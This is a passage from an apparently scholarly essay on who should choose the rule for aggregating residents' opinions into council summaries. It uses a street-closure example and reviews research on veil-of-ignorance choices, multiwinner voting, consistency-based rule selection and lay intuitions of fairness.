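Barberà and Jackson show that when a group has two options and everyone's preferences are known, voting on the rule is pointless because it just repeats the vote on the proposal. If the proposal has enough supporters to pass, they can block any rule change that would stop it, and if it has too few, its opponents can block any change that would let it pass.

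The manager's team should therefore agree on a rule before anyone asks about office attendance, preferably one that will apply to all of the coming year's summaries. Someone in the majority on attendance may be in the minority on holiday dates, so everyone has a reason to want a rule that treats the minority decently.

It doesn't help people who already know they will usually lose. C will still have trouble walking next year, and that will matter in many questions about the street. The residents in Barberà and Jackson's first example don't know what the next proposal will be, but they know how their own side usually votes, so they want thresholds of four and eight.

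### Choosing behind a veil of ignorance

Rawls's veil of ignorance also removes this knowledge, in imagination. He predicted that people behind it would choose principles that favour the worst-off, while the economist John Harsanyi predicted that they would maximize the overall return. *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* (Weidinger, McKee and colleagues, 2023) tested the idea in five online studies with 2,508 participants.

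Each participant joined a group of four that harvested trees for money with help from an AI assistant. The other three members were computer bots, although most participants believed they were people. The researchers randomly assigned each member one of four fields, which ranged from sparse to dense. The participant chose the assistant's principle for the whole group, which was either to help the most disadvantaged players or to collect as many trees as possible by helping those with the densest fields. Some participants chose before learning which field they had, and others chose afterwards.

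| Study | Participants | What was different | Odds of choosing to help the worst-off, behind the veil compared with outside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 239 | Basic version | 9.3 times as high |
| 2 | 890 | Larger repeat | 2.6 times |
| 3 | 891 | Live game with moving figures | 2.2 times |
| 4 | 253 | Participants knew the others were bots | 4.5 times |
| 5 | 235 | Principles labelled only "A" and "B" | No reliable difference |

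The smaller studies give rough estimates. In study 1, the true figure could plausibly lie anywhere between 2.7 and 37.6.

Caution about ending up in a sparse field explains only a little of this. In study 1, attitudes to risk accounted for 6.5 percent of the variation in choices behind the veil, while whether people mentioned fairness in explaining their choice accounted for 51 percent. (People may also mention fairness to justify a choice they have already made.)

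The researchers then gave participants a new field and asked whether they would choose the same principle again. In study 2, some people who had chosen to help the worst-off now had a dense field and would gain by switching. Among them, 66 percent of those who had first chosen behind the veil kept their principle, compared with 30 percent of those who had known their position. This is relevant to stability because Barberà and Jackson expect a rule chosen behind a veil to survive only if it is self-stable once people know their positions. But the second round was hypothetical, so participants lost nothing by keeping their principle.

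For the street, the main limitation is that each participant chose alone. Weidinger and colleagues avoided the regress by telling each participant that they had been picked to decide for the group. Ten residents behind a veil could still disagree, and would need a rule to settle it. Participants also had only two principles to choose from, neither of which resembles majority rule or a proportional rule. And C, who has trouble walking, can't forget that when choosing a rule. A council can still adapt the experiment by describing several imaginary streets, asking residents which rule they would want if they might be anyone there, and only then opening the consultation.

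### The work of choosing

*Position: AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (Enríquez, Pei and Pentland, 2026) warns that complex policy information can overload people's attention, and that this may be hardest on those with less education or time. If every consultation began with a debate about voting theory, the residents with time to take part would choose the rule.

A default largely avoids this. The council could announce that its summaries give each view space in proportion to its support unless residents ask for something else. Most residents wouldn't ask, so the default would decide most cases, and whoever set it would have much of the power meant for the residents. Overriding it therefore has to be easy. For a written summary, the council could let any resident request a second version under a different rule and print it beside the first. This would be harder for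 a decision, since the street cannot be both open and closed. Replacing the default altogether could require a large majority of residents, so that a narrow majority couldn't change the rule whenever it wanted.

A more serious objection is that people may not understand the choice they are making. In the first three studies by Weidinger and colleagues, 30, 114 and 184 participants failed a short comprehension test, between an eighth and a fifth of each sample, even though there were only two principles and a bonus for correct answers. The researchers excluded these people, so the results describe only those who understood the choice. A council cannot exclude residents in the same way. When participants in Study 5 saw charts of what each principle would do without a description in words, the veil had no reliable effect on their choice. Residents should therefore get both worked examples and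 a plain sentence about each rule. Someone neutral should write the sentences, because "protects the worst-off" and "lets one person outweigh nine" can describe the same rule.

Still, patients decide whether to have an operation after someone has explained it, even though they don't understand surgery as well as surgeons do. Enríquez and colleagues take a similar view of AI in public debate. They want participants to reach the conclusions themselves, with AI assistance that is optional and transparent, and they want governance structures that keep democratic processes under human oversight. They cite Deliberation.io, an open-source platform that communities can adapt, audit and govern democratically. Their demand rules out a chatbot that silently picks the rule. But it leaves open which humans should be in charge, and they could include the manager who wants everyone in the office.

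### Majorities that choose majority rule

If the street votes on its rule by majority after the comments are in, bloc A will choose majority rule and get S1. The shopkeepers and C will get nothing, even though they took part in the vote. Voting before the comments come in helps the shopkeepers, who may be on the winning side next time, more than it helps C.

Requiring unanimity would protect C, but it would also let C hold out for maximin and any member of bloc A hold out for majority rule, so the street might never get a summary. Whatever happens if talks fail then becomes the real rule, and someone has to choose that in advance too.

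An outside authority has its best claim here, because it can limit the majority's choice of rule without making that choice. The council's standing orders could require every summary to mention any serious hardship a resident reports, whatever rule the street adopts. Bloc A could then choose majority rule and the summary could recommend full closure, but the council would also read that one resident cannot walk far and depends on a car.

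## The rule changes with the context

The remaining answer to who should choose is that nobody should fix one rule for everything, because the right rule depends on the situation. If the street used majority rule for every text, including a letter that all ten residents must sign, Bloc A would settle the letter's wording and the other four would refuse to sign. A proportional rule would do no better, because the letter would ask for full closure in its first six sentences and for access by car in its last.

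*Collective intelligence through aggregation* (2026) gives this some theoretical support. It checks six kinds of rule, including plurality, the median and the average, against a list of basic requirements, such as treating all participants alike. Each kind meets several requirements but not all of them, and no rule can meet them all when a question connects three or more issues. Like Arrow's theorem, this result leaves open which requirement to give up. The choice can reasonably differ between a letter that ten people will sign and a report on public opinion.

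### What the summary is for

A council could want at least four things from a summary. One is a record of what residents think and how many hold each view. A proportional rule fits this purpose because readers judge how common a view is partly from how much of it they see, as Koehler's experiments with film reviews suggest.

A letter for everyone to sign needs something close to maximin, but each person either signs or doesn't. Suppose residents sign any text they rate 5 or higher. S3 is then the only one of the three statements that all ten would sign, and maximin selects it. But if a fourth draft got a 9 from nine residents and a 5 from C, maximin would rank it equal to S3, although nine people like it much better. A better rule is to keep only the drafts that everyone would sign and choose the one with the highest total rating. This rule also works when no draft qualifies. Without S3,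 maximin would select S2, which C rates at 1 and would not sign, while the better rule would select nothing, and the summary should then report that the street has no common statement.

If the council has to act and wants a recommendation, there is a good case for the utilitarian rule. Suppose the council makes ten such decisions in a year, and each resident occupies each of the ten positions on the street once. Choosing the highest total every time gives each resident an average rating of 7, compared with 6.3 under majority rule and 5 under maximin. All ten residents, including C, are therefore better off under the utilitarian rule. The argument fails if the same person keeps losing, which is likely for C on questions about the street. It also fails if people exaggerate their ratings, in which case majority rule may be safer.

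The council may also want a warning about serious objections. For this it doesn't need a winning statement. It needs the list of people whose rating of the recommended statement $x$ is at or below some threshold $t$:

$$\{i : u_i(x) \le t\}.$$

With a threshold of 2, the list contains C and the three shopkeepers for S1, only C for S2, and no one for S3. The space given to an objection should not depend on how common it is, since a proportional rule would give no space to one person in 300. Exaggeration also does less damage here than under maximin, where a single false 0 can change the winner. A resident who falsely rates S2 at 0 only gains a sentence in the warning.

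| Purpose | Rule that fits | Result on the street |
|---|---|---|
| Describe the spread of opinion | Proportional | Six sentences for bloc A, three for the shopkeepers, one for C |
| Find a text all can sign | Highest total among the texts everyone accepts | S3 |
| Recommend an action | Utilitarian, or majority if people exaggerate | S2, or S1 |
| Warn of serious objections | List everyone at or below a threshold | C's objection to S2 |

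Many councils will want several of these at once, and a written summary can often provide them. One page has room for a recommendation of S2, a breakdown of six, three and one, and a note that C cannot walk far, each following its own rule. The rules conflict more sharply when the output is a single text, such as the letter, or a single act.

### Three principles for a slate

Election theorists have made a similar argument about committees. *Properties of Multiwinner Voting Rules* (Elkind, Faliszewski and colleagues, 2015) examines how well ten rules for selecting several winners suit three tasks. In a parliament, each member should represent roughly the same number of voters. A university shortlisting job applicants wants the strongest ones, and if two are very similar it should usually invite both or neither. An airline choosing films for long flights wants every passenger to find something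 to watch, so it should take at most one of two similar films.

Lackner and Skowron (2017), in *Consistent Approval-Based Multi-Winner Rules*, name the principles behind such tasks proportionality, individual excellence and diversity, and connect each with a voting rule. The three rules differ only in how much a person counts who approves several winners. As before, write $A_i$ for the statements that person $i$ approves and $W$ for the slate. Each rule selects the slate with the highest score

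$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} f\big(|A_i \cap W|\big),$$

but they use different functions $f$. For excellence, $f(j) = j$, so every approval counts in full. For diversity, $f(j)$ is 1 if the person approves anything on the slate and 0 otherwise. For proportionality,

$$f(j) = 1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \dots + \tfrac{1}{j},$$

so a second approved statement adds half as much as the first, and a third adds a third as much.

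Suppose the street's slate has room for three of six drafts. Three drafts call for full closure, for the sake of clean air, children's safety and quiet, and everyone in bloc A approves all three. Two ask for a delivery slot, and the shopkeepers approve both. One asks for access by car, and only C approves it.

| Slate | Excellence score | Diversity score | Proportionality score |
|---|---|---|---|
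| Three for closure | **18** | 6 | 11 |
| Two for closure, one for deliveries | 15 | 9 | **12** |
| One of each | 10 | **10** | 10 |

Every slate in the table wins under one principle and loses under the others. An editor who wants three popular drafts to develop further has a task like shortlisting and should use the excellence rule. A councillor who has to answer every kind of argument at a public meeting is closer to the airline, and needs one draft of each kind. If the three statements will stand in for the street in a larger debate, they resemble a small parliament, and two for closure and one for deliveries is the natural choice. (This is also a finer division than "describe the spread of opinion", which could mean the range of views or their frequency.)

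Elkind and colleagues list a further requirement for shortlists, that anyone on a list of three should stay on it when the list grows to four. The same seems desirable for a summary with short and long versions, because a councillor would be puzzled to find a view in the short version that is missing from the long one.

Researchers sometimes label the same rule differently. Lackner and Skowron tie the Chamberlin–Courant rule, which counts the people who approve of at least one winner, to diversity. Elkind and colleagues describe the same family of rules as aiming at proportional representation. *What Voting Rules Actually Do* (2025) lists the rule under both headings, calls its own classification subjective and finds two rules that fit no heading well. So a council that announces "a diverse summary" hasn't specified which rule it will use.

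### Picking the most repeatable rule

People who can't agree on a purpose could let the opinions themselves select the rule. Berker, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Rules to Pick a Rule*, call a procedure that does this a rule-picking rule. It takes a list of acceptable aggregation rules and a preference profile, and returns the rule that suits the profile best. Their own version, Aggregation by Consistency, has three steps:

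1. Divide the voters at random into two groups.
2. Apply each rule on the list to each group separately, and measure how far the two resulting rankings disagree.
3. Choose the rule with the least disagreement, on average, over the possible divisions.

Let $F$ be the list of rules, $\sigma$ the profile, and $\sigma^{(1)}$ and $\sigma^{(2)}$ its two random parts. The method selects

$$\arg\min_{f \in F} \; \mathbb{E}\Big[KT\big(f(\sigma^{(1)}),\, f(\sigma^{(2)})\big)\Big],$$

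where $KT$, the Kendall–Tau distance, counts the pairs of options that the two rankings put in opposite order. A pair that is tied in either ranking counts as half, so a rule can't look consistent by declaring everything equal.

The idea comes partly from scientific reviewing. In 2014 and 2021, the machine learning conference NeurIPS had two panels review some of the same papers. The panels disagreed on more than half of the accepted ones, and many people took this as a sign that the process was arbitrary. Berker and colleagues similarly argue that if an aggregation rule would have given a different result with a different half of the voters, its result depends heavily on luck.

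The method also works with ratings, so it can compare three rules on the street. With three statements there are three pairs, and the largest possible disagreement is 3. Averaging over every way of dividing the ten residents gives these figures:

| Rule | Average disagreement | Its choice for the whole street |
|---|---|---|
| Most first places | 0.79 | S1 |
| Utilitarian | 0.94 | S2 |
| Maximin | 1.25 | S3 |

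The method picks the rule that counts first places, and the street gets full closure.

Berker and colleagues judge rule-picking rules by several formal tests. Theirs passes these:

- If all voters turn their rankings upside down, it picks the mirror image of the rule it picked before. Counting first places becomes counting last places, for example.
- If only the first choices carry information, because everything below them is in random order, it picks the rule that counts only first choices. Berker and colleagues prove that a method which picks whichever rule gives voters the most total satisfaction always fails this test, however it measures satisfaction.
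- If every rule on the list treats all voters alike and all options alike, so does the whole procedure.

The method fails two other tests. It may pick the same rule for two groups but a different rule when they merge. An option can also fall in the final ranking because some voters moved it up, if their change switches the rule. A shopkeeper who came to like S2 better could make S2 lose, which would be hard to explain to them. Berker and colleagues show that both failures are unavoidable for a method that passes the tests theirs passes, and in their experiments such cases were usually rare.

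A positional scoring rule gives a fixed number of points for each place in a ranking, as Borda's method does, and there are infinitely many such rules. Berker and colleagues also prove that deciding whether any of them would produce identical rankings in two given halves is NP-complete, which means that nobody knows a method that is fast for every large case. This matters little to a council with a list of five or six rules, because a computer can try each one on a sample of random divisions. Berker and colleagues ran their experiments on a laptop, mostly with ten divisions per profile.

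### Is a repeatable rule a fair one?

Maximin comes last on the street because C can be in only one of the two halves. Maximin puts S3 first in the half with C and never in the half without C, so the two halves can't fully agree, however the residents are divided. Any rule that lets one unusual person change the result will have this problem, so the method is biased against rules that protect very small minorities.

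Berker and colleagues found the same pattern in real data, reviewers' scores for 119 proposals to use a telescope. They randomly split each proposal's scores in half, ranked the proposals once from each half, and compared the two rankings on a scale where 0 means perfect agreement and unrelated rankings would average about 0.5. Ranking by average score gave 0.364. Ranking by the lowest score, which is maximin, gave 0.444, the worst of six methods. This is a reasonable objection to maximin for telescope time, because a low score may just come from a harsh reviewer. C's low rating for S2, however, comes from a difficulty in walking.

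In a large group, the method is less biased but also less useful. If the street had 6,000 residents like those in bloc A, 3,000 shopkeepers and 1,000 people like C, each half would almost certainly contain hundreds of each. Each of the three rules would then give the same result in both halves, and the method would produce a tie between S1, S2 and S3. Someone would have to write a fixed order of preference among the rules to break the tie. Such ties may be common. Berker and colleagues tested 25 American city elections, and in 21 of them at least one rule had no disagreement between the sampled halves.

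A rule can also give the same people too little weight every time. The most repeatable rule returns the same ranking whatever anyone thinks, and Berker and colleagues exclude it by allowing only rules that treat all options and all voters alike. Counting first-place votes meets that condition, but it doesn't take into account how much C dislikes S1, however the street is divided.

The method makes most sense when a correct answer exists. Berker and colleagues simulated 100 voters who each ranked 10 of 100 items with random errors, and found that the rules with the most consistent results also came closest to the true ranking. They note that there may be no true ranking when people legitimately disagree. Even then, it seems unfair if a consultation hears 300 of a town's 30,000 residents and a different 300 would have produced the opposite recommendation. A rule with consistent results protects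 the town against that. On the street, everyone has already commented, so there is no other sample to worry about.

Berker and colleagues suggest a more modest use, checking rules already in force. All 25 elections had used instant-runoff voting, and in some of them it was the least consistent rule tested. Formula One changed its points system in 2003 and 2010, and both changes made season rankings more consistent. A council could decide which rules are acceptably fair, then use consistency only to choose among them.

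### Picking the rule that people will call fair

Berker's method does not involve asking anyone whether a result is fair, but Waterschoot and colleagues built their restaurant recommender around that question. Its six rules are the highest total, maximin, the highest single rating, the most ratings above a threshold, a form of majority rule, and turn-taking, in which group members choose one after another. The language model predicts how people would judge each rule's recommendation, and the system uses the rule with the best predicted judgment.

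The predictions come from a survey in which 288 people each rated recommendations for four imaginary groups. They rated whether each recommendation was fair to everyone, whether the members would be satisfied, and whether they would agree on it. Waterschoot and colleagues had a large model write short justifications for these ratings, then tuned two small open models on both. The better model scores each recommendation five times, and the system averages the results. This requires 30 model responses per group and can take several minutes.

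To test the system, they recruited 284 new participants. Each saw recommendations for four groups of five friends, made either by one fixed rule or by the system. In one group everyone had similar tastes, in another everyone's tastes differed, the third had one dissenter, and the fourth had two camps. The table gives the average ratings on a scale from −3 to 3.

| Rule | Fairness | Satisfaction | Agreement |
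|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen by the system | 0.82 | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| Turn-taking | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| Highest total | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.76 |
| Maximin | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.68 |
| Most ratings above a threshold | 0.28 | 0.41 | 0.47 |
| Majority | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| Highest single rating | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.18 |

The system scored highest for fairness, but it led turn-taking by about an eighth of a standard deviation, and the differences in fairness between the seven conditions could be due to chance (p = .068). Of the three measures, only agreement differed between conditions at the study's significance threshold of .017. The evidence is stronger that the best rule depended on the kind of group, on all three measures (p < .001 each). In groups with two camps, for example, participants found the system's choices fairer than the choices with the highest total.

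This is good evidence for changing the rule with the group, but weaker evidence for letting a language model choose the rule. A short table that matches each type of group to a rule might work equally well, but the trial did not test one. The survey behind the training data already suggested such a table, with the highest single rating only for groups with similar tastes, turn-taking for groups with two camps, and the highest total when the type of group is unclear.

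The system's choices are also hard to predict. Across 16 groups, four of each kind, it used the highest total for six, turn-taking for four, maximin and the highest single rating for two each, and the other two rules for one each. It used four different rules for the four groups with two camps. For the four groups with a lone dissenter, it used the highest total twice and turn-taking twice. It never used maximin for those groups, although that rule seems designed for people in C's position.

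None of the participants belonged to the groups they judged, so none of them was the lone dissenter. The system learned what looks fair to a stranger who sees a table of ratings. Strangers have the advantage of having no stake in the result, but they also couldn't know why someone had given a restaurant a 1. The groups had also already visited three restaurants together, which makes taking turns appealing in a way it wouldn't be for a single decision about a street.

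### Matters that no rule should settle

Some disagreements may not be suited to being settled by any aggregation rule. Lin and Gan (2026) argue this about rules for AI behavior in *Position: Alignment Needs Rule-Class Routing Before Preference Learning*. They want developers to sort these rules into three classes before combining anyone's preferences. In their scheme, public prohibitions are suitable for aggregation. Rules on which reasonable people disagree should be defaults that users can change, and rules that protect rights or vulnerable people should be fixed constraints with a way to appeal.

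For the street, this would mean asking whether C's access by car is a preference or a right. If the law entitles C to reach the front door, the AI shouldn't weigh C's 0 for S1 against bloc A's six 10s at all. It should strike out S1, or add an exemption to it, and then let the residents rate what remains.

Lin and Gan use Arrow's theorem and related results to show that no procedure can safely combine unlimited disagreement about values. But those theorems don't determine which matters are rights. They accept that this is for institutions to decide, and ask the designer to state who has the authority to do so. The same question of who decides therefore comes up before the choice of an aggregation rule.

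### Whoever names the context

The main objection to a flexible rule is that the person who classifies the situation chooses the result. Like the manager with the comments about office attendance, an official can get any of three results by changing how the consultation is described. If the official presents it as a question of fact, such as whether closure would make the street safer, Condorcet's argument supports majority rule and S1. Presenting it as a request for a recommendation leads to S2, and presenting it as a search for common ground leads to S3. These labels attract less attention than an open choice of rule because they sound like descriptions.

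Flexibility also weakens accountability over time. A shopkeeper who loses under a fixed rule can point to last month's summary and demand the same treatment. If the rule changes with the context, the official can reply that last month's question was different, which is nearly always true.

Having a language model do the classification removes the official's motive, but it doesn't make the choice easier to challenge. Given identical prompts, Du's three models chose different options in 8 to 20 percent of cases. A tuned model may be more consistent, but its maker would still have to justify a choice based on predicted approval. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that predictive performance may not be enough in high-stakes settings, where the rule may need justification from the people affected or from an institution.

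The best reply is to publish the mapping from context to rule in advance. A council's version could be short:

- If a text needs everyone's signature, we choose the highest total among the drafts that everyone accepts. If there is none, we say so.
- If the council has asked for a recommendation, we choose the highest total and report what majority rule would have chosen.
- For every other summary, we give each view space in proportion to its support.
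- In all cases, we list every serious hardship that a resident reports.

Anyone can check the conditions in this list before the first comment arrives, such as whether the letter has ten lines for signatures. "If the group is deeply divided" would be a much worse condition, because somebody would have to judge it after reading the comments, when they already know whom each rule favours. The third line is a default, so an official who can't show that a special case applies has no discretion. The council should also record the purpose when it opens the consultation, because an official who could change it later would regain most of the power that the list takes away.

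Berker's method fits this reply only in part. A council can publish the method and its list of rules beforehand, and anyone with the rankings can repeat the calculation afterwards. But when residents write their comments, they cannot know which rule will apply. That may discourage some strategic exaggeration, as Holliday and Pacuit's work on secret rules suggests, but it also means nobody can object to the rule until it has produced a winner. Even publishing the tuned model's software would not help residents much, because they could rerun it but could not tell from it why one divided group got maximin and another got majority rule.

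A published mapping is itself an aggregation rule, since it turns every combination of purpose and opinions into a result. The earlier arguments about designers, officials and residents therefore apply to whoever writes it. But residents may find a mapping easier to agree on than a single rule for every purpose, because they can trade concessions. Bloc A could accept that every signed letter needs C's consent in return for majority rule on recommendations, and C could accept majority rule in return for a guaranteed line about hardship.

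## Which rules people think fair

Anyone writing a default rule, or a list that matches rules to purposes, could start from what people already consider fair. A designer might copy their views into the system, or a council might defer to them. Both approaches assume that people have reasonably clear views about aggregation that don't change with how the problem is described. Researchers have tested this mostly by asking people to choose on behalf of others and then working out which rule fits their choices.

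### Choosing for a group from its rankings

Ambuehl and Bernheim (2021), in *Interpreting the Will of the People*, asked 405 Swiss students to choose for groups of five. In one part, each option was a way of assigning five online tasks, such as filtering hate speech or transcribing audio, to five paid workers. In the other, each was a 30-franc donation to a Swiss political party. The students saw how each member ranked the options, but saw only geometric symbols in place of the options, so they couldn't favour their own party or decide that a worker was wrong to dislike a task. A quarter of the students were choosing for a real group, but no student knew which rankings were real, so they had a reason to take every choice seriously.

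Many of the rules they might have used differ in a single number. With three options, a scoring rule gives 1 point for a first place, $s$ points for a second place and nothing for a last place. If $s$ is 0, only first places count. If it is one half, the rule is Borda's method, and if it is 1, the rule picks whatever the fewest people rank last. Suppose a share $p$ of the group ranks X first, the rest rank X last, and everybody ranks Y second. X then averages $p$ points per person and Y averages $s$, so the rule selects Y when

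$$s > p.$$

In a case like this, $s$ is the size of majority that a person would overrule for the sake of a compromise.

Ambuehl and Bernheim classified the students in four steps:

1. They listed 22 rules from the literature, including scoring rules with various values of $s$, runoffs, majority rule, and stricter versions that require a larger majority.
2. They worked out what each rule selects in 17 preference profiles. Up to relabelling, five people and three options allow only 42 profiles, and these 17 were the ones that best separate the rules.
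3. They assumed that each student follows one rule, but picks at random with some probability $\varepsilon$. If a rule without ties matches $m$ of a student's 17 choices, the probability of those choices is
$$\left(1 - \tfrac{2}{3}\varepsilon\right)^{m} \left(\tfrac{1}{3}\varepsilon\right)^{17-m}.$$
4. They assigned each student the rule that was most probable given the choices, treating all rules as equally likely beforehand.

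By this method, 62.5 percent of the students had an $s$ above one half, which means they cared more about sparing people their last choice than about giving people their first. Fewer than 5 percent followed majority rule, and 1 percent counted only first places. The rules fit the data well, matching all 17 choices for 42 percent of the students, and the average student seemed to choose at random in fewer than two profiles. Ambuehl and Bernheim also searched for groups of students whose choices were closer to one another's than to any listed rule. The largest such group was under 5 percent of the sample, and its choices differed from those of a listed rule in only one profile.

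The students' choices depended on the size of the majority. When three people ranked an option first and the other two ranked it last, 61 percent of the students chose an alternative that all five ranked second. When the split was four to one, only 29 percent did. Their choices in the other profiles put the median $s$ between three fifths and two thirds, which means the typical student protects a large minority but not a lone dissenter.

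In the street example, S1 scores 6 points, S2 scores $3 + 7s$ and S3 scores $1 + 3s$. S2 beats S1 whenever $s$ is above 3/7, so most of these students would presumably choose S2, closure with a delivery slot. None of the scoring rules selects S3, the maximin choice, partly because C ranks S2 second and the ranking doesn't show that C rated it 1 out of 10.

Nearly everyone sides with the majority when there are only two options and no further information. In one group of five, one member ranked the options A, B, C, another ranked them A, C, B, and the other three ranked them B, A, C. Most students (63 percent) chose A, which nobody ranked last. When Ambuehl and Bernheim made C unavailable but left it in the rankings, 57 percent still chose A. When they removed C from the rankings as well, 99 percent chose B, which three of the five members preferred. The third option matters because it gives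 the students a hint about how strongly the members feel.

### How stable are these principles?

The same students chose somewhat differently for political donations than for work tasks. On the seven profiles that appeared in both parts, the share with $s$ above one half was 13.6 percentage points lower for donations. Rules close to majority rule gained about 6 points.

Students' classifications in the work part correctly predicted 76 percent of their political choices, with partial credit for ties. Random guessing would score 33 percent. A stricter baseline, which shuffles the classifications among the students to keep the overall mix of rules but not who follows which, scores 65 percent. Most of the predictive success therefore comes from tendencies that nearly all the students share, and knowing a student's own classification adds about 11 points.

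For the country comparison, Ambuehl and Bernheim recruited 805 adults in the United States and 712 in Sweden, who directed donations of about $20 to one of four charities. They expected that different political traditions might bring different ideas of fairness, which could help explain why the two countries' policies differ so much. The distributions of rules were almost the same, and the small differences could be due to chance. In both countries, only 5 or 6 percent of participants seemed to use majority rule. When the researchers described a polarizing politician and one who was nobody's favourite but acceptable to most, 80 percent said the second better represented the will of the citizens. Two rich democracies are a narrow basis for claims about people in general, and the classification was rougher than for the students because it used only seven profiles of three options.

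A follow-up, *Politicians' Social Welfare Criteria* (Ambuehl, Blesse and colleagues, 2023), used the same method with 423 members of Germany's federal and state parliaments, about a sixth of those invited. One of its profiles is much like the street example. Three of five people rank option A first and option B second, and the other two rank B first and A last. About three quarters of the legislators chose B. Members of centrist parties put the most weight on avoiding last places, but no party's average member clearly put more weight on first places than on avoiding last ones.

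The legislators also estimated how much a citizen would pay to direct the donation to a first, second or third choice. Their average answers were about €18, €6 and minus €1, so they thought that moving from second to first mattered more than moving from third to second. If they had chosen by adding up these amounts, they would have picked the majority's favourite 64 percent of the time, but they picked it 41 percent of the time. Their estimates of how strongly citizens felt therefore don't fully explain their preference for compromise, and some of it seems to come from a concern for equality.

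A parallel survey of more than a thousand German adults found no significant difference between the public's choices and the legislators'. But members of the public underestimated how much both groups favoured compromise, even though Ambuehl and colleagues paid them for accurate guesses. A council that guesses what residents consider fair could easily make the same mistake.

### Adding or multiplying

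Rankings can't show whether people would add up ratings if they had them. Moore, Choi and Levine (2024) tested this in *Intuitions of Compromise* by comparing the utilitarian rule, which adds the ratings, with the Nash product, which multiplies them. They asked American adults to imagine that a health department was considering three proposals, each affecting three groups of equal size. The proposals would shorten waiting times or journeys, cut the cost of a visit, or add years of life. Participants saw exactly how much each proposal would benefit each group and picked the "best compromise".

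In the main set of cases, every benefit was 1, 51 or 101, and the Nash product and the utilitarian rule, which favors the highest total, led to different choices of proposal. Without visual aids, 54 percent of answers matched the Nash product and 17 percent matched the highest total. With charts, 67 to 76 percent matched the Nash product and 11 to 18 percent matched the highest total. One chart showed each proposal as an area matching its total, which should have helped the utilitarian rule, but people still preferred the Nash product.

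The result is clear, but it is less specific to the Nash product than it looks. With three equal groups and only these three values, the rules can clearly disagree in just one way:

| Proposal | Benefits to the three groups | Total | Product | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 51, 51, 51 | 153 | 132,651 | 51 |
| Uneven | 101, 101, 1 | 203 | 10,201 | 1 |

Maximin also selects the even proposal, and so would anyone who likes equal shares or doesn't want a group to end up with almost nothing. The wording of the question may also have encouraged this choice, since "compromise" suggests something in the middle. Moore and colleagues found the same tendency in a second set of cases with benefits from 1 to 101, and a separate comparison favoured the Nash product over maximin. They don't believe participants were multiplying in their heads. The safest conclusion is that people will give up a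 fair amount of total benefit to avoid leaving one group with very little.

Moore and colleagues gave the same cases to language models, and a 2023 version of GPT-4 did best. When the rules selected different proposals, it favoured the Nash product even more strongly than people did, but it often failed to pick a proposal that both rules selected. In the main set, it beat chance only when the prompt described how to calculate the Nash product. Claude 3 behaved similarly, and smaller models were closer to guessing.

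These models are now old, and the newer ones in Du's audit calculated without error. But a model that can calculate doesn't necessarily share people's preferences. GPT-5.6 Sol strongly favored the highest total on Du's random ratings, which looks like the opposite of what Moore's participants wanted, although Du never mentioned compromise.

### The same numbers with a different meaning

All these studies treat a benefit of 51 as the same no matter who receives it or why. Yaari and Bar-Hillel (1984), in *On Dividing Justly*, tested that assumption by asking how to divide 12 grapefruit and 12 avocados justly between Jones and Smith. Jones's body gets 100 milligrams of a vitamin from each grapefruit and none from avocados. Smith's gets 50 milligrams from each grapefruit and each avocado. Both care only about the vitamin.

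The utilitarian rule gives Jones all the grapefruit and Smith all the avocados, so Jones gets 1,200 milligrams and Smith gets 600. Maximin gives Jones 8 grapefruit and Smith everything else, so each gets 800 milligrams. Most respondents were applicants to the Hebrew University in Jerusalem, who found the puzzle at the end of their entrance examination. Each answered only one version. In some versions, the numbers described how much Jones and Smith would pay for each fruit, or how much vitamin they believed it contained, instead of what their bodies needed. Yaari and Bar-Hillel also varied Smith's number. The table shows the percentage of respondents who chose each division.

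| What the numbers describe | Smith's number | Respondents | Maximin | Utilitarian | Half of each fruit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needs | 50 | 163 | 82 | 2 | 8 |
| Needs | 20 | 146 | 82 | 3 | 4 |
| Needs | 9.1 | 52 | 38 | 12 | 17 |
| Tastes | 50 | 122 | 28 | 35 | 9 |
| Tastes | 20 | 102 | 6 | 47 | 12 |
| Beliefs | 50 | 145 | 51 | 7 | 34 |

When Smith's number is 20, giving each person an equal amount, 400 milligrams, reduces the total from 1,440 to 800. Even so, 82 percent chose this division when Smith needed the vitamin, but only 6 percent chose the corresponding one when Smith liked the fruit less. Any formula that uses only the numbers must treat the two cases alike.

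The tastes version changed more than the meaning of the numbers, because it described tastes through prices. This may have made people think of a market, where the fruit goes to whoever will pay most. But the answers could also shift when every version was about needs. In another puzzle, Jones needed one vitamin and a little of a second to absorb it, while Smith needed only the second. The pairs of benefits that Jones and Smith could reach were exactly the same as in the first puzzle. Support for equal benefits was 37 percent instead of 82, and support for the highest total was 38 percent instead of 2. (One of the original choices was missing from the list by mistake, but only 8 percent had picked it the first time.)

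People also limited how much they would give up for the worse-off. When Smith's number fell to 9.1, equal amounts meant only about 200 milligrams each, and most respondents no longer chose them. Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer's experiments on income distribution point in a similar direction. Their groups mostly chose the highest average income above a guaranteed floor, which protects the poorest without letting them decide everything. For a set of ratings, the corresponding rule is

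$$\arg\max_x \sum_i u_i(x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \min_i u_i(x) \ge f.$$

For the street, this rule selects S2 if the floor $f$ is at most 1, S3 if it is above 1 but at most 5, and nothing if it is above 5. The rule is attractive because it combines two concerns that people evidently have, but someone must set the floor, and for the street that choice determines the result.

### Stable principles and changing answers

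Ambuehl and Bernheim found principles that hold across domains, while Yaari and Bar-Hillel found that changing the description of a problem can reverse the answer. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the researchers varied different things. Ambuehl and Bernheim changed the subject of the decision from work to politics, but the Swiss students still saw only symbols and rankings. The students never learned why a worker ranked a task last, because the researchers hid the reasons so that students couldn't discount preferences they disagreed with. Yaari and Bar-Hillel kept the fruit and the numbers the same and changed the reasons behind the numbers.

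A person can consistently avoid last places when there is nothing else to go on, and also think that a medical need deserves more protection than a taste. The evidence on stability shows that individual students who favoured compromise in one part tended to do so in the other. Yaari and Bar-Hillel's respondents, by contrast, answered one puzzle each, so nobody knows whether the same people would have been the most egalitarian in every version.

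The studies' results still partly conflict. If the reasons for a preference matter as much as the fruit puzzle suggests, a principle inferred from rankings alone may seldom be the one people would apply to a dispute they understood. Researchers could test this by showing the same people the same rankings with and without reasons.

### What a default could copy

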